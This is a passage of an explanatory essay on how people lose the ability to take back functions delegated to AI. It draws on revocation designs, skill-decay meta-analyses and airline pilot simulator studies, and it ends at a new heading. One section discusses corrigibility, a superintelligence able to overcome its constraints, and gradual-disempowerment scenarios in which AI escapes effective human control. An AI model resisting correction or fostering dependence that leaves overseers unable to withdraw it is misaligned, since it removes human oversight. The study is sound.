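# Loss of human fallback capacity and the difficulty of taking back functions delegated to AI

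## What it takes to take back a delegated function

Delegation is handing over a task to someone or something else, along with the authority to carry it out. A government delegates to a contractor, an airline to an autopilot, and a hospital to a program that reads scans. Each usually keeps the right to end the arrangement, but can still lose the ability to do the work itself. A city that closed its repairs department ten years ago can cancel its repair contract tomorrow, but it will have nobody to send when a boiler breaks.

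A *delegated function* is a task or service that people once performed themselves and have handed to a machine, a contractor or an AI system. *Taking it back* means humans perform it again.

Designs for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, tend to provide good ways to revoke an agent's authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents working inside a user's online accounts, asks that revocation cancel the agent's credentials and stop any pending automated actions. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking one grant of authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperates. Neither design provides a person to do the agent's work afterward. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, sets a harder standard by requiring that the team be able to give the work back to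 a human "without friction or stigma".

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines a task as reversible to the degree that someone can undo its effects, so drafting an email is reversible and executing a financial trade is not. A function made up entirely of reversible tasks can still be impossible to take back. For example, an office can delete a bad email draft written by an AI, but it can't take over the drafting if nobody there can write a better one.

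### How a revocable grant becomes irrevocable

The argument has five steps.

1. People delegate a function because the delegate does it better or more cheaply.
2. They stop practicing it. Staff move to other work, and employers stop hiring and training successors.
3. The capacity to do the work lapses.
4. Withdrawing the delegation comes to cost more than continuing it, because whoever withdraws must rebuild the capacity and live through the gap.
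5. Nobody withdraws. The grant remains revocable on paper and has become irrevocable in practice.

Steps one to four are empirical, and any of them can fail in a given case. An employer can block the second by scheduling practice. The third depends on how fast the skill fades. The fourth compares costs, and the result will differ between a payroll office and a power grid. The fifth is mostly an inference, which follows if the holder of the right picks the cheaper option.

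A delegation described as "irrevocable in practice" is usually too expensive to revoke for ordinary failings, rather than impossible to revoke. If withdrawal would cost $10 million while the old staff are still employed and $200 million after they have left, for example, a delegate doing $50 million of damage would be removed in the first case but kept in the second. The higher threshold leaves the delegate a great deal of room to perform badly. Withdrawal would still be worthwhile to prevent a $500 million disaster, provided there was time to rebuild.

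The steps also reinforce one another. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which people who practice less find independent work harder or more burdensome, which makes further delegation more attractive. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) attributes the risk to this loop rather than to delegation itself. In the model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a person whose skill has fallen to nearly nothing barely recovers even after the AI is removed. Managers may not anticipate this. *AI Debris* (2026), on what failed AI systems leave behind, observes that organizations often expect the old abilities to return by themselves once they remove the system.

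### The parts of fallback capacity

*Fallback capacity* is whatever would let humans perform a delegated function again. It starts with people who can still do the work. It also requires teachers, because a few remaining practitioners can keep a service going for a while but may not be able to train the next hundred. The work needs machines, spare parts and software that runs without the AI. It also needs institutions with a budget, legal authority and someone whose job is to order the function taken back.

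The records needed to take back a function are easy to underrate. They include manuals and drawings, but also the *operational state*, which is the information the function needs at a given moment, such as open cases, commitments, exceptions and the reasons for past decisions. Nurses who know how to give a drug cannot give it safely without knowing who has already had a dose.

Taking back a function requires some tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but have not written down and often cannot put into words, such as a machinist's feel for when a cut is going wrong. People learn it mainly by practicing beside someone who already has it, so it can be lost with the last such person even if every manual survives.

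*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on how firms should prepare to lose an AI system they depend on, says a documented fallback with no resources behind it "is not a control". The fallback must have staff who can do the work without the AI and who practice it often enough to keep the fallback usable. The paper calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has scrapped the manual process or let it deteriorate.

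For dependencies that cannot have a fallback, the same paper recommends planning an exit and, where feasible, putting the AI model behind an interface that lets the firm switch providers. This is sensible advice and will be enough for many firms, but it leaves the function with an AI. Switching helps if a provider raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but much less if all the available models share a flaw or people lose trust in AI systems generally, because the replacement would be suspect too.

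### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why capacity lapses. It covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, in which automatic controls ran the normal operation and a human operator stood by for trouble. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noticed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

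Taking back a delegated function requires practice. Experienced operators change a plant's output with few adjustments, and it moves smoothly to the new level. Novices overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge wrote that "physical skills deteriorate when they are not used", especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. The takeover is also likely to require more skill than an ordinary shift, because something has usually gone wrong with the process.

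Operators who stop practising lose understanding as well as dexterity. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to improvise from knowledge of the process, and this knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practice mostly fails to stick. Monitoring does not provide that practice, and people are poor at it anyway. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy figures without taking them in. She also reported some concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, experience that later generations would not have.

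Taking back a function also requires knowing the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to form predictions and make decisions about the plant, not just to take in readings. Someone who must take over in a hurry has to act without those predictions and decisions.

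Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most spending on human training. Plant operators get trained in the normal course of work only when alarms are frequent.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives that irony a formula. Let *π* be the rate at which the AI fails, *φ* the speed at which people gain skill by working cases on which it fails, and *γ* the speed at which skill erodes on the cases they leave to it. To hold their skill steady, humans must work a share of all cases equal to

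*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

If people gain and lose skill at the same rate, they must work two-thirds of cases when the AI fails half the time, and about 95% when it fails one time in twenty. For radiology, the paper puts the figure above 90%, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying the AI. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from handling a case the AI would have got right. The paper also considers a version in which actively checking correct answers builds some skill. If checking taught as much as working a failure, *π* would drop out and the required share would be *γ* / (*φ* + *γ*), however reliable the AI became.

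In her short paper, Bainbridge reasoned from a few studies and from experience of industrial plants. She gave no rate at which skill decays and did not claim that decay is inevitable. She suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on simulators, although no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to attend the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, so some people will keep practicing if left alone.

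The argument once made about control rooms is now made about law. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises Bainbridge's objection to this requirement, that a regulation can give overseers the power to intervene but cannot ensure that they still know when to use it.

### Authority for very capable AI

Bainbridge's operators had to recover one plant, but proposals to give authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields) raise the same difficulty for courts, ministries and whole economies. The usual safeguard is that humans can withdraw the authority. Much of the debate about that safeguard concerns *corrigibility*, an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that corrigibility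 is hard because a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints it could overcome. The paper also warns that even the more successful grants of temporary power, such as the Roman dictatorship, tended to expand and become normal when the conditions holding them in check weakened. Even if engineers solved corrigibility completely and the system stopped as soon as anyone asked, someone would still have to run the courts.

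Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has worried for years that nobody would be able to take back functions delegated to machines. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) describes a possible future in which humanity is "progressively enfeebled as machines take over the management of our entire civilization". The machines might recognize this danger and limit their help so that people had to exert themselves, but Russell expects that people would find this tiring and be tempted to build slightly more helpful machines. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimated that people have put about a trillion person-years into learning to be competent, because things would otherwise fall apart. He thought that once the need goes, the culture that rewards learning might "decay very rapidly" unless people act to prevent it. This is a conjecture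 about motivation, which Russell illustrates with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. The conjecture hasn't been tested, because there is no society without a practical need for skill.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could erode human influence even if nobody is lazy. On this account, economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, that dependence disappears, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that do not. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for instance when companies enriched by AI spend money on shaping policy. People might still vote and nominally hold sovereignty while AI systems advised the politicians, wrote the legislation and implemented most of it. The eventual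 loss of human influence would be "effectively irreversible".

Human fallback capacity can weaken through anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over. People can therefore stop practicing these abilities before they have delegated anything to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the leverage that comes from being needed, which is a larger loss than the loss of skill. A population that kept every skill alive through drills would still have lost that leverage, although it could at least threaten to do without the machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The five-step argument does not depend on this assumption and applies even to a payroll program that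 never improves, once the payroll clerks have gone.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook and so stays hungry. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far short of superintelligence can cause that loss.

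Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult "because it lacks a workable alternative". The important question is whether the delegation "remains reversible in practice". An off switch lets people interrupt a known component, but intervention also depends on whether they can find the dangerous process, observe what it does and have the authority to act. It depends too on how much else relies on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. Sienicki and Sienicki do not weight or measure these factors, so people can use the list to question a deployment but not to estimate its risk. They also say that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, other options and institutions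 able to revise the arrangement.

### The case for letting skills go

Most lost skills are not missed. Gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to scribes, but as *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM says, each such advance brought progress to society along with the lost jobs. Armies no longer keep longbowmen as a fallback for rifles. It is also normal to depend on what we don't understand well. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that everyone already relies on pilots, translators, farmers, nurses and infrastructure that they barely understand.

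*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* allows that people who do less of the work themselves may become better at supervising it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that keeping the old skill takes resources now, for a skill people may need later. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes aiming for "governable dependence", which means keeping human capacity where people must supervise, contest, recover or answer for the work, and not trying to preserve it elsewhere.

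Most of this is right, and it rules out any plan to preserve everything. But the comparison with farmers is limited. People who cannot grow food depend on others who can, and who can train apprentices, while a function handed entirely to AI may leave no such people anywhere. The archers are a poor guide because nobody adopted gunpowder on the understanding that they could go back to bows. When a government grants authority to an AI system on the express condition that it can withdraw the grant, being able to do without the system is part of the terms.

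*Metis AI* (2026) draws on work by Arrow and Fisher from 1974, who showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has a value of its own, called "quasi-option value". A calculation that treats the decision as a one-time choice will underestimate this value. Keeping a trained team in reserve preserves such an option, though it will look wasteful in every year the team isn't needed. According to *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, keeping a skill is most likely to be worthwhile when it is expensive to reacquire, hard to substitute, or especially useful when the AI fails or circumstances change. It is still possible to spend too much on a reserve team, and the sensible amount for any particular function depends on how quickly the skill fades and how long people need to regain it.

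## How fast unused skills decay and what relearning costs

*Skill decay* is the loss of trained skills or knowledge through lack of use. Psychologists have measured it for more than a century, usually by training people on a task, testing them at the end of training, and testing them again after days or months away from the task. Three meta-analyses have pooled the results of these experiments. All three found that skills fade, but they differ on how much is lost in the first few weeks, and none had much data on gaps of more than a year.

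### Effect sizes and the 1998 estimate

One experiment counts typing errors and another scores soldiers on assembling a machine gun, so reviewers convert the results to a common unit, the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, and a negative *d* means that people got worse. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread at both tests, *d* can be converted to a percentile. At *d* = −0.5, the average person who had stopped practicing would score at about the 31st percentile of freshly trained people. At −1 it would be the 16th percentile, and at −1.4 the 8th.

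*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) gathered 189 data points from 53 articles. It reported an effect size (*d*) of −0.01 immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without practice. The second figure implies that about 92% of freshly trained people would outperform the average person who had gone that long without practice. The paper instead interprets it as the average participant performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which doesn't follow, because *d* measures the loss relative to the spread between people, not as a fraction of the original score.

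The −1.4 figure is also less reliable than it looks. The paper's table gives −1.27 for gaps of more than a year, which is closer to the 10th percentile, and that estimate comes from three data points. The same table shows a larger loss after one to two weeks than after a year.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period but kept only procedural skills, which Tatel defines as learned actions that involve bodily movement. This includes putting a breathing tube into a patient but not reciting the steps. The table below compares the two sets of results, with the number of data points in parentheses.

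| Time without practice | *d* in 1998, all tasks | *d* in the repeat, movement skills scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91, including gaps under a day) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
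| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls steadily, and several entries depend on a handful of experiments. But movement skills hardly faded in the first week, so the steep early loss in the 1998 figures probably came from tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables. Beyond six months, both columns show a loss of at least one standard deviation.

### A monthly rate of decay

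*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the version of Tatel's study that appeared in Psychological Bulletin, is the largest of the meta-analyses, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Earlier reviewers sorted periods without use into bins of unequal length, but this analysis treats time as continuous and so gives a monthly rate of decay. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, while speed and scores that mix speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. People lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed scores.

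The dissertation shows where these figures come from. For accuracy, the fitted line is roughly

*d* = −0.25 − 0.08*t*,

where *t* is the number of months without practice. After a year this gives about −1.2, or the 12th percentile of the freshly trained. Training had raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations in the first place, so the line uses up the whole gain at around 15 months. By the same method, Tatel put the complete loss of trained speed at about 27 months and of mixed performance at about 30.

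Those last two figures are extrapolations, because the longest gap in the calculation was 24 months. The decline also can't stay linear forever, because people who once trained would eventually perform worse than people who never did. Tatel also tried curves, which fitted the accuracy data better but implied that skill came back at some point without practice, so Tatel kept the straight line.

The length of the gap explained only about 5% to 15% of the variation between results, depending on the type of score. The rate of 0.08 a month is an average over very different tasks, so it predicts the loss on any one of them poorly. An employer could reasonably use this rate to decide when to start worrying about an unused skill, but would have to test its staff to learn how much they had lost.

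### Why the three analyses disagree

The remaining meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010), found milder losses, with an average *d* of −0.38 across 111 effects from 35 manuscripts. That would put the lapsed person at about the 35th percentile. Losses for gaps of more than a day ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap.

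This conflicts with the 2025 result less than it seems. According to Tatel, Wang had no data on gaps longer than 180 days, and a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month adds up to only about half a standard deviation in that time. Differences between tasks could easily hide such a trend. In Wang's own regression, longer gaps were associated with greater decay once other factors were controlled for.

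The choice of tasks explains much of the rest. Of the 178 data points that Arthur and colleagues kept after removing outliers, 111 came from artificial tasks such as mazes and tracking a moving target. Tatel found that accuracy fades faster on laboratory tasks than on real ones. Arthur and colleagues' 1998 figures therefore probably overstate how much job skills decay over short gaps.

The 2025 analysis left out purely mental tasks, so it doesn't cover office work such as drafting a contract or auditing accounts. The two older analyses included mental tasks and found more decay in them than in physical ones. Arthur and colleagues put the average loss at −1.15 for cognitive tasks and −0.75 for physical ones. Wang found the greatest decay in tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical ones. Many of the functions that people now delegate to AI are of this kind, and the best-measured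 decay rates may be too low for them. It's hard to know by how much, because studies of how people forget lists of syllables are a poor guide to how they lose a skill like auditing a bank.

### What slows the decay

Overlearning means continuing to practice after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to get a task right, five more attempts count as 50% overlearning. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found that overlearning moderately improved retention (*d* = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues saw little difference between degrees of overlearning, but 83% of their data points lacked information about it. Tatel suspects that the protection comes from practicing until a skill is automatic, which most training courses never achieve. If so, people who did a job every day for years should retain the skill better than people who took a short course as designated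 backups.

Occasional use helps too. In Tatel's data, even infrequent chances to perform the task slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations a month, a large effect given that the average loss is 0.08. Some of these chances were earlier tests in the same experiment, so an employer that tests its reserve staff is also giving them practice. The evidence that occasional use slows the loss of speed was much weaker. Only about a tenth of the accuracy results involved such chances, and the people who got them may have differed in other ways.

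In both Wang's data and Tatel's, people seem to retain skill at complex tasks better than at simple ones. This may be because they have to think harder to learn complex tasks, or because complex tasks take longer to test, which gives people time to relearn them during the test. Tatel found that the real-world tasks were more complex than the laboratory ones, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of complexity from that of the setting.

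The largest difference Arthur and colleagues found was between people tested in the setting where they had trained (−0.94) and people tested under changed conditions (−2.07). The second figure would put the average person who had stopped practicing at about the 2nd percentile, but it comes from only four data points. If anything close to it holds up, people would be poorly prepared to take over in an emergency, because emergencies rarely resemble training.

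Teams have to recover their coordination as well as their members' individual skills. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, searched for papers published since 2012 and found 67 on the decay of individual skill but only three on teams. They then trained 81 university students, in 27 teams of three, to run a simulated rescue at a burning oil rig. Each student played one role, such as helicopter aviator, in team missions and all three roles in solo missions. Training took five hours over two days, and the students came back after an average of 73 days.

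The average solo score had fallen from 141 to 86, out of a possible 600, and the average team score from 279 to 211. How much a team lost depended on what its members did first when they returned. Teams that started with a team mission scored about 93 points below their old level, while teams whose members each flew one ten-minute solo mission first were down by only about 35. Starting with a team mission didn't help solo scores to a comparable degree, presumably because each member practiced only one of the three roles. Only ten teams started with a team mission, so the size of the benefit from flying solo first is uncertain, but trying it takes only ten minutes per person.

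### Experts and long gaps

These experiments mostly follow people for a short time after they first learn a task. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel excluded two of those 14, of five and ten years, when calculating the monthly rate because they were so much longer than the rest.

The percentile conversions don't apply to experts either. They compare a trainee who is out of practice with newly trained people, whereas a surgeon with 20 years of practice starts far above the newly trained and could lose a lot of skill and still outperform them. Tatel cites reports that medical residents returning from research posts, and the faculty supervising them, thought the residents' technical skills had slipped. Military physicians back from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had seldom performed while away. Both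 findings rest on opinions rather than measurements of skill. Simulator studies of airline pilots, and trials that take an AI assistant away from doctors, test experienced people more directly.

An average loss of skill can also sharply reduce the share of people who meet a pass mark. Suppose 69% of newly trained staff meet the standard for working unsupervised. If everyone's skill then falls by 1.5 standard deviations, only about 16% will still meet it. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. A manager who counts certificates would badly overestimate how many staff could take over from an AI system.

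### Relearning is faster than learning

Someone who has lapsed doesn't start again from zero. Psychologists call the benefit *savings*, meaning the share of the original learning time that a person does not need the second time:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time to learn).

The longest tests of savings are also among the oldest. Swift, an early researcher who tested himself, practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days restored his full skill, he saved 78% of his original practice time. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested his relearning after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. According to Tatel, people in these early typing and juggling studies usually started below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it. The studies show that savings can last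 for decades, but they covered only a few enthusiasts doing simple tasks, so they don't provide an estimate for modern professions.

The students in the oil rig experiment also recovered quickly. By the end of one two-hour session, their average scores had passed the old level both alone (162) and in teams (299). But they had trained for only five hours before the gap, so part of this gain was probably initial learning they had not yet finished. In military research that Tatel cites, however, simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what soldiers had lost on tasks such as operating a tank's gunner position.

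Fast relearning also makes decay look smaller than it is. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel coded, people did better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those results came from gaps of more than a week. One likely reason is that people relearn during the test. A golfer who misses the first putt badly and then sinks the next nine will have a good average. That average is a fair summary in golf, but an average can hide a poor start in CPR, where the quality of the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient survives.

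An organization that has to switch to manual operation immediately depends on how well its people perform at the first attempt, which will probably be worse than published decay rates suggest. If it can take a function back over several months, initial performance matters less because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and a workforce that performs very badly at first may be adequate fairly soon.

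### The price of returning, and who can return

Studies of skill decay usually count relearning in attempts, hours or days, which makes it difficult to put a price on. The training cost that Tatel quotes is for beginners, a 2013 estimate of $36,000 per recruit for basic training in the US military. It can still illustrate how the bill grows. Let *C* be the cost of training a newcomer, *s* the savings of a lapsed worker, and *p* the share of positions that former staff are available to fill. The average training cost per position is then

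*C*(1 − *ps*).

If training a newcomer costs $36,000 (*C*) and relearning saves 78% of that, the figure from Swift's typing, refilling every position with lapsed staff would cost about $8,000 each. If half the old staff have gone, the average rises to about $22,000, and if all have gone, to $36,000. These figures are hypothetical and leave out wages, supervised practice, fresh licensing and the cost of service failures in the meantime, which for doctors or pilots could easily exceed the cost of the teaching.

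A generation that never learned the skill has no savings, even if the organization did the work until recently. Even if each former employee's savings lasted for decades, *p* would keep falling as people retired, moved away or died. An employer estimating the cost of taking a function back should therefore count its remaining former practitioners as well as the months since they last practiced. The formula also assumes that somebody can still teach the newcomers. Once nobody can, *C* goes up, because newcomers have to work out the method before they can learn it.

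## Airline pilots flying by hand after years of automation

Computers do most of the flying on airliners, so airline pilots are a good group for studying how experts keep a skill they seldom use. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes of the average flight, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024). RASG-PA is the air safety group for the Americas within the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel.

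### What pilots take over when the automation disconnects

The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director calculates how the aircraft should pitch and bank and displays this as a cue. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but leaves the flight director on steers by hand but only has to follow the cue.

Other systems automate mental work. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position, calculates times and fuel, and turns the aircraft toward each new waypoint. A separate alerting system monitors the engines and instruments, identifies many failures and recommends responses.

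*Manual reversion* means switching from automated to human operation, usually at short notice. When an autopilot disconnects, a pilot has to take the controls at once and hold a safe attitude and speed by scanning the instruments. The crew also has to find out what failed. If the navigation computer has also failed, they must work out where they are and what comes next.

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic. The airspeed readings became unreliable, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The crew could have kept the Airbus A330 flying by holding a normal pitch and power setting. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after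 the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) lists the crash among the prominent disasters that point to weak manual flying. But researchers cannot separate the effect of lack of practice from the effects of surprise, darkness and confusing warnings by studying a single accident. They can do this better with simulator experiments, because every pilot faces the same failure.

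### Steering survives better than navigation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Eleven at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to maintain their skills, but only two also turned off the flight director, and none practiced navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route.

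In one part of the experiment, the pilots flew by *raw data*, steering from the basic instruments with no autopilot or flight director. In another, they navigated by radio beacons and paper charts without the flight management computer. The table shows how often they made an error large enough to matter in operation.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| **Steering by raw data** | |
| Off course during arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
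| More than 10 knots off speed during arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| More than 300 feet off altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Off the runway's centerline beam on approach | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Off the descent beam on approach | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| **Navigating without the computer** | |
| Wrong final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Wrong heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 (38%) |
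| Misjudged the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 (44%) |

With the autopilot on, the pilots still missed 8% of their speed assignments and 2% of their altitudes during arrival, so flying by hand added only a modest number of errors. Those who strayed from the approach beams noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Hand flying was less reliable when pilots had to abandon an approach and climb away, which is a busy moment. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one type of hand flying and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues list the higher rate under raw data in their table, but in their text they report it for pilots who had the flight director.

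Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they then had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Four pilots failed to descend to altitudes they had just read aloud from the chart, and the average altitude error was 4,686 feet.

The researchers also secretly turned off the alerting system and blocked the simulated speed sensors, much as ice had done on Flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 flew slowly enough to trigger the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column when a stall is near. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

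Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by following along as the computer navigates. When asked at intervals what was on their minds, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on and 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the suggestion, but generally less attentive pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse. The experiment also did not include scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. However, they had all trained extensively on radio beacons, so they were probably better at navigating with them when they qualified.

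### Recent landings count for more than total hours

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared pilots who land often with pilots who rarely do. The study tested 126 pilots from one European airline, which chose them at random. Short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and long-haul pilots flew one set up as the larger A340. The averages for each group come from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a follow-up analysis of the same pilots.

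| Group | Pilots | Flight hours | Landings flown in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots had to follow the instrument landing system, two radio beams that mark the runway's centerline and the correct descent path, by hand, using raw instrument readings. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams than short-haul pilots. Long-haul first officers generally had more difficulty than short-haul first officers, despite having twice the flight hours. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or years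 since flight school.

The 2014 paper by the same team compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, some of whom probably also took part in the team's other study. Licensing standards allow a pilot to drift by one dot on the cockpit display's scale. Seven of the captains (26%) exceeded that limit at some point in the approach, compared with two of the first officers (7%), and the captains' typical error was more than twice as large.

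The fleets differed in aircraft as well as practice. An A340 weighs over four times as much as an A320. The researchers answer that Airbus designed the two to handle alike and that pilots of both must meet the same limits. This is reasonable, but the aircraft may still have had an effect. In the 2014 comparison, the first officers had also practiced manual flying in their latest simulator sessions, while the captains' sessions had focused more on executive decisions. That is still a difference in practice, but it means everyday landings may not fully explain the gap in performance.

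Haslbeck and Hoermann found that hand flying erodes, while Casner and colleagues found it mostly intact. Both can be right because they used different thresholds. In their NASA experiment, Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the indicator reached the end of its scale, well beyond the one-dot limit of a European license check, so a pilot could fail that check and still count as on course. They also compared steering with navigation in the same pilots, while Haslbeck and Hoermann compared the steering of well-practiced and less practiced pilots. Most likely, steering gets rougher without practice but usually remains good enough to land, while pilots lose track of the flight more often. The meta-analyses by Arthur and colleagues and by Wang likewise found more decay in mental tasks than in physical ones.

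The NASA pilots were also volunteers. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that volunteers for such tests tend to be fairly skilled, so they had the airline assign pilots to their own test. Pilots' hand-flying skills may therefore be somewhat weaker than the NASA figures suggest.

### Pilots who stopped flying altogether

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined time away from flying rather than use of automation. The researchers tested 24 pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320. Eight were current, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. Each flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

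All 24 landed from stable approaches. The pilots who had been away took five to eight seconds longer to act on an air traffic control request to climb faster, and two of those away longest forgot to call for the landing checklist. The returning pilots still knew how an aircraft performs and what a normal flight looks like, but their knowledge of the automation had faded more. Pilots engaged the wrong autopilot modes and could not find the page they wanted in the flight management computer. One who had been away for over a year reported having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

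Eleven of the lapsed pilots returned five months later, and ten again landed from stable approaches. The eleventh abandoned the approach after realizing the aircraft was not set up for landing. Some weaknesses seemed unrelated to absence. Half of all 24 pilots made mistakes programming a holding pattern into the flight management computer, with no difference between the groups.

The study had eight pilots in each group, so it can suggest which skills fade but not how fast. Its scenarios included no equipment failures. The good landings therefore show that pilots can return to a routine flight after a year or two when the automation is working, but they are much weaker evidence of how pilots would handle an emergency.

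Recall improved during the simulated trip, much as other lapsed skills return quickly with use. RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis by Puentes in which flying skill recovered by up to 75% after as little as five minutes of practice. That is encouraging for an airline bringing pilots back from leave, but less so for emergencies, since the crew of Flight 447 had less than five minutes in total.

### Rules that keep pilots in practice

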